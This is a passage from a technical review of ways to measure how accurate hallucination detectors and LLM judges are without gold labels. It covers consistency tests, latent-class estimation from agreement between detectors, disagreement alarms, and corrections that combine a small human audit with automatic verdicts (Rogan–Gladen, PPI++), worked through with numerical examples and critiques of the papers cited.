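The RAGAS metrics, by contrast, scored one answer and its retrieved text without using the earlier correct answer. Some also measure something other than correctness, such as whether the answer is faithful to the retrieved text. If the passage retrieved in the marathon case mentions the runner's job, the new answer is faithful to it, and a high faithfulness score is correct even though the answer is wrong.

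Kim and colleagues acknowledge that RAGAS was not designed to test robustness. They argue that the filtering was necessary, since a change in an answer that was already wrong would be hard to interpret, and that all the methods were tested on the same cases. The results do support the narrower conclusion that RAGAS scores are a poor way to find these faults. On the financial dataset ConvFinQA, the highest RAGAS F1 was 0.131, about what a program would get by flagging every answer.

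In normal use, nobody removes the questions that the system already gets wrong before the input is changed. If it gives the same wrong answer after a harmless change, there is no violation. A fairer comparison would include these questions and give RAGAS's factual-correctness metric the original answer as its reference.

### Consistent preferences: SAGE

Consistency tests can also grade LLM judges that compare answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test that needs no human labels. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. Each time, it picks the better answer or declares a tie.

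SAGE uses two measures:

- Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which the judge's preference changes when the two answers swap places.
- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

With three answers, A, B and C, there are three pairs and six verdicts. Three possible judges would score as follows.

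| Judge's verdicts | Instability | Order violation |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, in both orders | 0 | 0 |
| The same, except that whichever of A and B comes first wins | 1/3 | 1 |
| A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in both orders | 0 | 2 |

Feng and colleagues tested 13 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent. Its instability was 0.072 when the answers came from six models of varying ability and 0.250 when they all came from one model.

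The two measures overlap heavily. Each unstable pair requires at least one changed verdict, so the order violation is at least 15 times the instability. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easier set, that minimum is 1.08, and the reported value is 1.091. Across all 13 judges and both sets, unstable pairs account for 89% to 99% of the order violation, so true cycles like the one in the table's last row contribute little to it.

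Both measures rose with the judges' error rates on labelled benchmarks. The Spearman correlations for instability and order violation were 0.802 and 0.791 on LLMBar, and 0.890 and 0.879 on RewardBench2. But the 13 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that SAGE can distinguish the more accurate of two similarly capable judges.

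Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate students judge answers to 50 questions from each set, with different students judging the two orders of each pair. The students' instability was 0.145 on the easier set and 0.332 on the harder one, where their order violation was 6.523. The researchers conclude that human judgments are an unreliable gold standard. However, two students with firm but opposite preferences would count as unstable, whereas SAGE compares each model with itself. The human figures therefore mostly measure disagreement between people and are not directly comparable with the models'.

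SAGE tests preferences between answers, not whether the answers are true. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would score a perfect 0 on both measures, provided no two answers had the same length. A judge that called every pair a tie would also score 0. Any detector that gives each answer a fixed score would too, because fixed scores always produce a consistent ranking.

### Consistent but wrong

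A detector that rarely changes its verdict will look stable in invariance tests whether or not it is accurate. One that flags every answer, or none, passes them all. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that MiniCheck and UniEval had the most stable scores under seven kinds of rewriting. But Kulkarni and colleagues had found that UniEval's consistency metric labeled every response in two test sets as a hallucination.

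Invariance tests alone put only loose limits on accuracy. Suppose a tester runs a yes/no detector on 100 answers and a paraphrase of each, and the two verdicts differ for 20 pairs. Each of those 20 pairs contains exactly one wrong verdict, and each of the other 80 contains either none or two. The detector has therefore made between 20 and 180 mistakes in 200 verdicts, an error rate of 10% to 90%. If no pair had differed, the range would be 0% to 100%.

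Directional tests expose a detector that always gives the same verdict, provided they require the score to change. Such a detector's score doesn't rise when someone deletes the supporting sentence, or fall when someone corrects an error. In an example from Ludwick and Hsiao, a toxicity scorer passes if its score does not drop noticeably after someone adds insults to a text, so a program that always returned the same score would pass.

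A detector can pass all these tests and still be wrong about most comparisons between answers. Suppose its scores depend partly on the topic.

| Topic | Score for a sound answer | Score for a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Refunds | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose a detector passes the consistency tests: paraphrasing an answer doesn't change its hallucination score, deleting the evidence raises it by 0.2, and correcting an error lowers it by 0.2. Suppose also that the detector scores every refund answer higher than every billing answer. If 90% of the hallucinations are about billing and 90% of the sound answers are about refunds, a randomly chosen hallucination scores lower than a randomly chosen sound answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The AUROC is then 0.19, far worse than guessing. The tests miss this because each one compares two versions of the same case, so the effect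 of the topic cancels out. Comparing a billing answer with a refund answer would reveal the problem only if the tester already knew which one was a hallucination.

A stricter test could require a yes/no detector to leave the original answer unflagged and to flag it after the evidence is removed. Passing would show that both verdicts were right, but only if the tester already knew that the evidence supported the original answer. This is therefore a labelled test, and like tests that use planted errors, it may be a poor guide to how well the detector catches natural hallucinations.

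Consistent mistakes are common, at least among models that answer questions. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions altered in ten ways, such as by paraphrasing the question or reordering the options. They recorded 23,170 results, each covering one question and one kind of alteration. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant.

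Consistency was still informative. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, 5.8% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. They recommend using a small labelled sample to estimate how many errors remain among the consistent answers before relying on consistency in a new field.

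## Estimating accuracy from how detectors agree and disagree

Consistency tests compare a detector with itself, so they miss the mistakes it makes every time. Other detectors may not make the same mistakes. Under strong assumptions, an evaluator can run several detectors on the same answers and estimate each one's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without gold labels.

The idea comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with errors in patient records when nobody knows the right entry. Applied to yes/no detectors, their method has four steps:

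1. Guess the label of each answer, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the prevalence and each detector's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures to work out how likely each answer is to be a hallucination, giving more weight to the detectors that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Statisticians call this latent-class estimation because the true label is hidden (latent). It usually assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one detector's errors don't help predict another's. The result can depend on the first guess. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) found a way to get a better first guess and showed algebraically why agreement carries information about accuracy.

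### Solving for three detectors

Suppose half the answers are hallucinations. A detector's verdict is +1 if it flags an answer and −1 if it does not. Its skill *s* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or equivalently twice its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) minus 1. Guessing has a skill of 0, and a perfect detector has a skill of 1.

Let *m* be a detector's average verdict over all answers. Its average verdict is then *m* + *s* on hallucinations and *m* − *s* on sound answers. If two detectors make independent errors within each group, the average product of their verdicts is

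- (*m*₁ + *s*₁)(*m*₂ + *s*₂) on hallucinations
- (*m*₁ − *s*₁)(*m*₂ − *s*₂) on sound answers.

The average of these two products is *m*₁*m*₂ + *s*₁*s*₂. The covariance of the two detectors is this average minus *m*₁*m*₂, so

covariance of detectors 1 and 2 = *s*₁*s*₂.

The evaluator can calculate the covariance from the verdicts alone. One covariance can't separate the two skills, but three detectors give three covariances for three unknown skills. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves a single skill, squared:

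*s*₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃.

For example, detectors with skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 have pairwise covariances of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The first detector's skill is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the others.

Parisi and colleagues' general formula multiplies every covariance by 4*h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the prevalence of hallucinations. At 5% prevalence this factor is 0.19, so an evaluator who wrongly assumed balanced classes would estimate skills of 0.35, 0.26 and 0.17, which are in the right order but far too low. Three detectors are still enough when the prevalence is also unknown, because their eight possible combinations of verdicts give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence).

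Small covariances are also harder to measure. Suppose each of the three detectors is as accurate on hallucinations as on sound answers. With 1,000 answers, half of them hallucinations, the smallest covariance is 0.24 with a standard error of 0.03. If only 5% are hallucinations, it is 0.046 with a standard error of 0.026. Reducing that error to a tenth of the covariance would take about 31,000 answers, which may be feasible because nobody has to label them.

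### Two detectors on two sets of answers

Two detectors can be enough if the evaluator has two sets of answers with different prevalences. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed this for two medical tests given to two populations. Each set of answers supplies three independent frequencies, so the two sets together supply six, as many as there are unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

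A company could use billing questions and contract questions. Suppose 5% of the billing answers and 20% of the contract answers are hallucinations. Detector A has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 14% of the billing answers and 26% of the contract answers. Detector B has 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 13% and 22%. From billing to contracts, the flag rate rises by 12 percentage points for A and 9 for B, in proportion to their skills of 0.8 and 0.6. The evaluator gets the remaining figures from how often both detectors flag the same answer.

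This works only if each detector has the same error rates on both sets. If B's specificity were 85% on contracts, its flag rate would rise by 13 points, and it would appear more skilled than A. Solving the equations would then put A's sensitivity at 67% instead of 90%, even though A had not changed. This problem is realistic because detectors often do worse on longer or harder documents.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) adapts the method to machine-learning classifiers, including those running on private or encrypted data. If there is only one population, Slote and Lee use clustering to divide it in two. With two classifiers and two populations, the six unknowns can usually fit the six frequencies exactly whether or not the classifiers are conditionally independent. A goodness-of-fit test then cannot check that assumption, although Slote and Lee say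 it easily can.

### Most detectors must beat chance

Reversing the sign of every skill leaves the covariances unchanged. Skills of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 also give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Agreement therefore can't distinguish three good detectors from three that are systematically wrong.

Parisi and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most of the classifiers are better than chance. A single detector that is worse than chance can then be identified by its negative covariances with the good ones. If most detectors are worse than chance, the method classifies the good detectors as bad and vice versa.

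Hallucination detectors don't always meet this condition. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, for example, Semantic Entropy and LUQ did worse than guessing on RAGTruth. An evaluator who combined several detectors of this kind on documents could get the ranking backwards.

Some evaluators use labels to make sure that the detectors do better than guessing. In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2024) applied Dawid and Skene's method and others to the verdicts of small LLM judges. They started with ten judges and used a few labelled examples to remove those that were close to guessing or worse, which left eight for TruthfulQA. Dawid and Skene's method then beat majority voting on all three tasks, including the dialogue part of HaluEval. Their version of the method assumed that the two labels were equally common, which would be badly wrong for most products.

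### What shared errors do

Now suppose the first two detectors share some of their errors. In the example with skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, if each detector is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, the first is wrong on 10% of answers and the second on 20%. With independent errors, they would both be wrong on the same 2% of answers. If they are both wrong on the same 7% instead, their covariance rises from 0.48 to 0.68.

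| Detector | True skill | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 1 and 2 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The method treats the related detectors' extra agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it overestimates their accuracy and underestimates that of the independent detector.

Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. For example, two related detectors might each have a skill of 0.5 and an independent one a skill of 0.6. If shared errors again add 0.2 to the related pair's covariance, the estimates become 0.67 for each related detector and 0.45 for the independent one, so the best detector appears to be the worst.

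The evaluator can detect the mistake from the data only if it produces an impossible estimate. An estimate of 0.95 looks normal, but if detector 2 in the table had made every one of detector 1's errors, detector 1's estimated skill would have been 1.03, which would have alerted the evaluator.

A fourth detector allows a partial check of whether the errors are independent. If they are, *c*₁₂*c*₃₄, *c*₁₃*c*₂₄ and *c*₁₄*c*₂₃ must all be equal. Adding an independent detector with a skill of 0.5 to the example gives 0.136, 0.096 and 0.096, so some detectors must share errors. But the check can't identify which ones, because the same covariances also fit skills of 0.95, 0.71, 0.34 and 0.42, with detectors 3 and 4 sharing errors.

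The check fails completely if all the detectors follow the same misleading feature. Parisi and colleagues studied a "cartel" of classifiers that predict a target other than the truth. Their method tolerates a small cartel, but the covariances within a cartel depend on how well each member predicts the cartel's target. If every detector responded mostly to answer length, the estimated skills would reflect how well each one measured length, and those estimates could still be perfectly consistent with each other.

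### Looking for the least dependence

In 2014, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, tried to relax the independence assumption. They start from the rate at which two classifiers agree:

agreement = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂,

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *e*₁₂ is the rate at which both are wrong. If errors may depend on each other, many sets of error rates fit the observed agreement. Their method chooses the set with the least dependence.

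They tested it on four classifiers that sort noun phrases into 15 categories, such as rivers and drugs, with about 20,000 labelled examples per category. The estimated error rates were off by 0.49 percentage points on average. When they assumed that three of the classifiers were independent, the estimates were off by 2.82 points on average, and some were impossible. On a second dataset, with classifiers that matched brain scans to passages of a novel, the estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

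For the three detectors in the table, choosing the solution with the least dependence would still give the wrong skills, because skills of 0.95, 0.71 and 0.34 fit their agreement rates with no dependence.

The noun-phrase classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as their separate error rates predict. This does not prove that conditional independence fails, because the measure does not account for the true label. At 5% prevalence, two detectors with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be wrong together about 11 times as often as predicted, even with conditionally independent errors, because both would err more often on hallucinations than on sound answers.

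### Fourteen validators with the same blind spots

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of shared errors. Language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and 14 models judged whether each comment was valid. People labelled the comments from six of the models that wrote feedback and found 453 invalid ones, about 7.5% of the total. Most of these made incorrect suggestions, and 91 referred to code that did not exist.

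Most validators accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. According to the paper's appendix, all 14 validators missed the same 26% of the invalid comments (about 29% in a figure caption). If each validator had independently missed 75%, the overlap would have been only about 2%.

Many validators missed more than 75%, so that comparison exaggerates the dependence. Independent misses could produce the 26% if each validator missed about 91% of the invalid comments. In that case, a majority vote would have caught fewer than one in 1,000 of them, but it caught 19.2%. Independence cannot explain both results. Some invalid comments were easy for many validators, while all the validators missed others.

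A latent-class method can barely distinguish a hallucination that every detector accepts from a sound answer. If all the detectors miss the same quarter of hallucinations, the method mostly measures sensitivity on the rest, so a detector that catches half of all hallucinations would appear to catch about two thirds. Jain and colleagues suggest concentrating human labels on outputs where validators disagree, but labeling those outputs would never uncover the errors that all validators miss.

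They also fitted a regression to estimate each generator's share of valid comments. Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 when people had labelled the comments of five generators. This is not a fair test of latent-class methods, because the regression uses only how often each validator accepted each generator's comments and ignores which comments two validators both accepted. Many different sets of error rates fit those totals equally well.

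Medical statisticians have had the same problem for decades. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) write in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* that clinicians rarely, if ever, find conditional independence believable. In their simulations, the model that assumed it did badly for most kinds of dependence. A popular model that allows a restricted form of dependence sometimes did even worse, so allowing for dependence does not guarantee better estimates.

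### Modelling the dependence between judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the dependence between LLM judges directly. An Ising model comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Here the judges take the place of atoms. If each judge *j* casts a vote *J*ⱼ of 0 or 1, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label, is proportional to

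exp(Σ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ),

where the second sum covers each pair of judges once. The number *h*ⱼ sets how readily a judge votes 1, and *W*ⱼₖ sets how strongly two judges tend to vote 1 together. If the values of *W* are the same for both labels, the best way to combine the votes is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for redundant judges. If they differ, the best rule must also consider which judges agree.

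The team proved that ignoring dependence between judges can reduce accuracy however many judges there are. In one example, each judge has a 50% chance of voting 1, whatever the true label, but the judges' votes tend to agree for one label and are more mixed for the other. A method that assumes independence can't extract any information from these votes, while the correct model's error rate falls towards zero as judges are added. A second theorem gives a similar result when each judge is better than chance. With six judges, the new method also beat the older ones on three real datasets, which covered relevance, toxicity and summaries.

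The Ising approach still assumes that items are independent and that dependence between judges comes only in pairs. It also needs more judges, because with separate values of *W* for each label, four judges have 21 unknowns but provide only 15 independent frequencies. With five judges, both numbers are 31. In the block-voting example, the votes can separate answers on which the judges vote together from answers on which they scatter, but without labels they don't show which group contains the hallucinations.

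Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tackles unequal reliability among judges who give ratings, for instance from 1 to 5. The model comes from educational testing. Each item has a hidden quality *θ*, and the probability that a judge rates it at least *k* is

*σ*(*αθ* − *β*ₖ),

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The thresholds *β*ₖ show how lenient the judge is. The reliability *α* shows how strongly its ratings respond to quality, so a judge with *α* near zero has little influence on the combined score.

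Ahn tested AGORA on 100 random panels of five judges, using summaries, dialogues and translations. With 50 summaries, its scores had an average correlation of 0.545 with human ratings, compared with 0.518 for the plain mean and 0.514 for Dawid and Skene's method. With all the items, its correlation was 0.001 to 0.012 higher than that of Dawid and Skene's method. The summary scores average four qualities, and only one of them, consistency with the source, concerns hallucination.

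AGORA still assumes that judges' ratings are independent once the quality is fixed and that every judge has a positive reliability. In Ahn's tests on panels that included two judges from the same model family, AGORA beat the mean in 96% of cases. But the mean also counts a shared error twice, so this result doesn't show that AGORA estimates such judges' reliability correctly. Ahn acknowledges that the combined score inherits any bias that all the judges share. AGORA offers less benefit for yes/no flags, because much of its advantage over Dawid and Skene's method comes from using the order of the ratings. Ahn proves that this advantage disappears with only two categories.

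### An alarm that needs no independence

Corrada-Emmanuel avoids assumptions about dependence by asking only whether all the detectors can meet a given standard. If two yes/no detectors disagree on 30 of 100 answers, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 30. Together they have made at least 30 mistakes, so at least one of them has made 15 or more, and they cannot both be more than 85% accurate.

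If the evaluator requires an accuracy above 85%, this disagreement sets off an alarm. The alarm is never false, provided the answers have true labels. It does not show which detector has failed, and it cannot detect mistakes that both detectors make.

An accuracy alarm is weak when hallucinations are rare. Two detectors that each flag 50 of 1,000 answers can disagree on at most 100, so their disagreement cannot rule out 95% accuracy for both. A requirement on sensitivity, the share of hallucinations a detector catches, works better. If the two detectors never flag the same answer, at most one of them catches any given hallucination, so they cannot both have a sensitivity above 50%.

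Corrada-Emmanuel extends the idea to several labels. A computer checks, for every possible answer key, whether all the graders could meet the standard on every label. It raises an alarm only if no answer key makes this possible.

The paper illustrates this with 25 comparisons between chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. The two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators, decide whether answer A is better, answer B is better or the answers are tied. The paper reports that no answer key would give both graders more than 50% accuracy on all three labels, which triggers the alarm.

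On the paper's own counts, this appears to be wrong. A key with 5 As, 15 Bs and 5 ties lets both graders pass:

| GPT-4's verdict | Panel's verdict | Comparisons | True labels in this key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 3 A |
| A | B | 2 | 2 A |
| B | B | 10 | 10 B |
| Tie | A | 1 | 1 B |
| Tie | B | 6 | 4 B, 2 ties |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | 3 ties |

With this key, GPT-4 is right on 5 of 5 As, 10 of 15 Bs and 5 of 5 ties. The panel is right on 3 of 5 As, 14 of 15 Bs and 3 of 5 ties. All six figures are above 50%, so the alarm should not go off.

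Both graders fell short of the standard when Corrada-Emmanuel compared them with votes by other human experts. GPT-4 was right on only one of four As, and the panel on only one of seven ties. The logic of the alarm is sound, but it would not have flagged either grader in this example.

An evaluator can also add an existing set of labels, such as those from an LLM judge, as one more grader. If this sets off the alarm, either the labels or at least one of the detectors must fall below the standard.

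### Learning from true statements alone

The theorem by Karbasi and colleagues concerns a different use of labels, learning to detect hallucinations. They proved that a detector can learn to do this from true statements alone exactly when it could use those statements to work out which of the possible "worlds" is the real one. Learning theorists have known since the 1960s that identifying the real one is often impossible.

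A small example shows why. Suppose the statements are whole numbers. In world 1 only the number 1 is true, in world 2 only 1 and 2 are true, and so on. In one last world, every number is true. The generator produces every number, so it hallucinates in every world except the last. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly until it reports hallucination, which it must eventually do because this could be world 1. The adversary then adds the number 2 and waits for the same report, then adds 3, and continues forever. Every number eventually appears, so this is the last world and the generator never hallucinates, but the detector keeps reporting that it does.

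The paper's own example contains an error, though it does not affect the theorem. The example's worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A detector can succeed here because the smallest number to appear eventually identifies the world, but the paper states that none can.

A detector given labelled false statements only has to check whether the generator can produce each one, and report hallucination as soon as it finds one the generator can produce.

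To grade a finished detector on a fixed set of answers, an evaluator needs only the true labels of those answers and does not have to learn a rule that separates every true statement from every false one.

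## A small human audit combined with many automatic verdicts

People can find mistakes that all the detectors share, but they can check only a sample of the answers. A few hundred human labels can still show how often an automatic verdict is wrong, and an evaluator can use that error rate to correct the verdicts on thousands of other answers.

### Correcting a judge's hallucination rate

Suppose an LLM judge flags 12% of a generator's answers. In an audit, people find that its sensitivity *j* is 85% and its specificity is 95%, so its false-alarm rate *g* is 5%. If *h* is the prevalence of hallucinations, the judge's flag rate is

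*p* = *hj* + (1 − *h*)*g*,

and solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*p* − *g*) / (*j* − *g*) = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 8.75%.

As a check, if 875 of 10,000 answers are hallucinations, the judge correctly flags 744 of them and wrongly flags 456 of the 9,125 sound answers. That makes 1,200 flags, or 12% of all answers.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the flag rate and in both of the judge's error rates. The interval matters because an audit of 200 answers can easily misestimate the judge's specificity by two percentage points, which has a large effect on the corrected rate. That rate would be 6.4% if the true specificity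 were 93%, and 11.0% if it were 97%.

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the human labels between sound answers and hallucinations. When hallucinations are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so most labels should go to sound answers. In the example, the best split of 200 labels is about 173 sound answers and 27 hallucinations. A random sample would have a similar split, with about 182 sound answers and 18 hallucinations.

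The paper's example of how many labels are enough is too optimistic. It assumes a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and says that about 200 labels, split equally, give an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in this example accepts 30% of all answers, so the generator's estimated accuracy is zero and the formula cuts the interval off there. Even with this cutoff, the formula gives a width of about 13 points for 200 labels, and it takes about 400 to get below 10. If the generator's accuracy were 50%, 200 labels would give an interval about 18 points wide.

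### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's flag rate without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its flag rate on all the answers. Suppose the judge flags 12% of all the answers. In a sample of 200, people find 18 hallucinations (9%) and the judge flags 25 answers (12.5%). The judge's rate is 3.5 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate for all the answers is 12 − 3.5 = 8.5%.

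A later version, PPI++, lets the evaluator decide how much to rely on the judge:

*h* = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample).

Setting *λ* = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The evaluator chooses the *λ* that makes the estimate least variable, so a poor judge gets little weight.

The next table gives each method's margin of error in the running example, with 200 randomly chosen labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. The figures come from the standard variance formulas.

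| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.1 points |
| PPI | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 points |

Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse here than ignoring the judge. It uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates and ignores how many hallucinations the sample contained, which is useful if the sample is random. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the judge is imperfect but better than chance. It also proved that no well-behaved estimator beats PPI++ on yes/no labels.

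Rogan–Gladen works better than PPI when the labelled sample is not random. Suppose an evaluator reuses an old labelled set in which half the answers are hallucinations. The same judge would flag 45% of that set, 5 points too few, so PPI would add 5 points to the 12% and report 17%, about twice the true rate. Rogan–Gladen would still give 8.75%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the labelled set and the test set had different shares of correct answers. Rogan–Gladen was the only one of the five estimators they compared that stayed unbiased.

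### Weak judges and borrowed error rates

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by *j* − *g*, the same measure of skill that the agreement methods try to estimate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, its skill is 0.2, so the division multiplies any error in the numerator by five. In simulations with such a judge, Chen, Lu and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

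They also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Each of three datasets had 414 to 494 votes, and they used a tenth of these as the human sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, averaging the 41 to 49 human votes and ignoring the judges. That would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges, whose skill was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing.

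Evaluators comparing several generators can safely measure a judge's error rates on one generator and reuse them for the others only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Suppose a judge has 85% sensitivity on two generators, but its specificity is 95% on generator A and 90% on generator B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. If 5% of A's answers and 3% of B's are hallucinations, the judge flags 9% of A's answers and 12.25% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 5% for A and about 9% for B, so B looks much worse than A even though it hallucinates less.

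*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a skill of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
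| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates more than doubled the judge's mistake. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval still excluded the true value.

On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied, and the judge's skill did not differ significantly between them. But the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore treats a significant difference in skill as a reason not to share error rates, but does not take the lack of one as proof that sharing is safe. Evaluators should report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each generator, with intervals, and say whether they shared any labels between generators.

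A judge's error rates can also vary within one generator's answers, as they did between short and long answers in the Helsinki audit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has an extension that lets them differ between kinds of output. An evaluator who uses the extension needs human labels for each kind.

### How many labels a judge can save

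Lee and colleagues worked out when an estimate from a judge, corrected by Rogan–Gladen, is more precise than one from the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of at least 85.4% if half the answers are hallucinations, and at least 95.8% if 5% are. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

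PPI++ does better, but its savings have a limit. Dorner and colleagues proved that, with random sampling and yes/no verdicts, no unbiased method can make *n* human labels worth more than

*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the running example *ρ*² is 0.48, so 200 labels plus unlimited judge verdicts are worth at most about 390 labels alone.

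Their main theorem is that if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the generator, and is right at least half the time, *ρ*² cannot exceed one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations and the judge makes 50 mistakes. The most useful such judge catches all 50 hallucinations and raises 50 false alarms. Only half its flags are correct, and people still have to find out which half, so the human labels give an estimate as precise as about 1.9 times as many would without the judge. The judge helps less if some of its 50 mistakes are misses, and not at all if all of them are, because it then flags nothing.

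The theorem also applies to measuring the accuracy of a yes/no detector. An LLM judge that is no more accurate than the detector can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it grades.

A judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to how many human labels it can save. If 95% of answers are sound, a judge that flags 1% of answers at random agrees with people 94% of the time but saves no labels.

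In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible saving was usually less than a factor of two, and often much less. The exceptions were mostly strong judges grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Earlier work they cite found a gain of only about 10% from the automatic metrics of 2018, such as word overlap.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the generator can save more human labels. If it makes half as many, for example, the bound rises from two to four. A judge is most likely to have this advantage when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as may be the case when only the judge has a reference answer.

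An evaluator with several judges can also use human labels to learn how informative each judge's verdicts are. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against discarding weak judges, because a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time once labels show that its votes should be reversed. In tests on preferences between answers, the full panel of 104 judges reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300 to do the same.

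Those results look too good. Each wrong verdict adds at least 0.69 to the total log loss, so an average of 0.01 means that at most 1.4% of verdicts were wrong. Before Li rescaled the panel's probabilities, 6.4% were wrong. On another benchmark, the same calculation gives an error rate of at most 2.3% after rescaling, compared with 26% before. Rescaling alone is unlikely to remove so many errors, so something other than the judges' votes may have revealed the labels.

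### Auditing a detector

Measuring a detector's sensitivity takes more labels than measuring a hallucination rate, because people have to find the hallucinations the detector missed. For example, if a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers, people might check 200 random flagged answers and 200 random unflagged ones.

| | Answers | Checked | Hallucinations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
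| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 180 |

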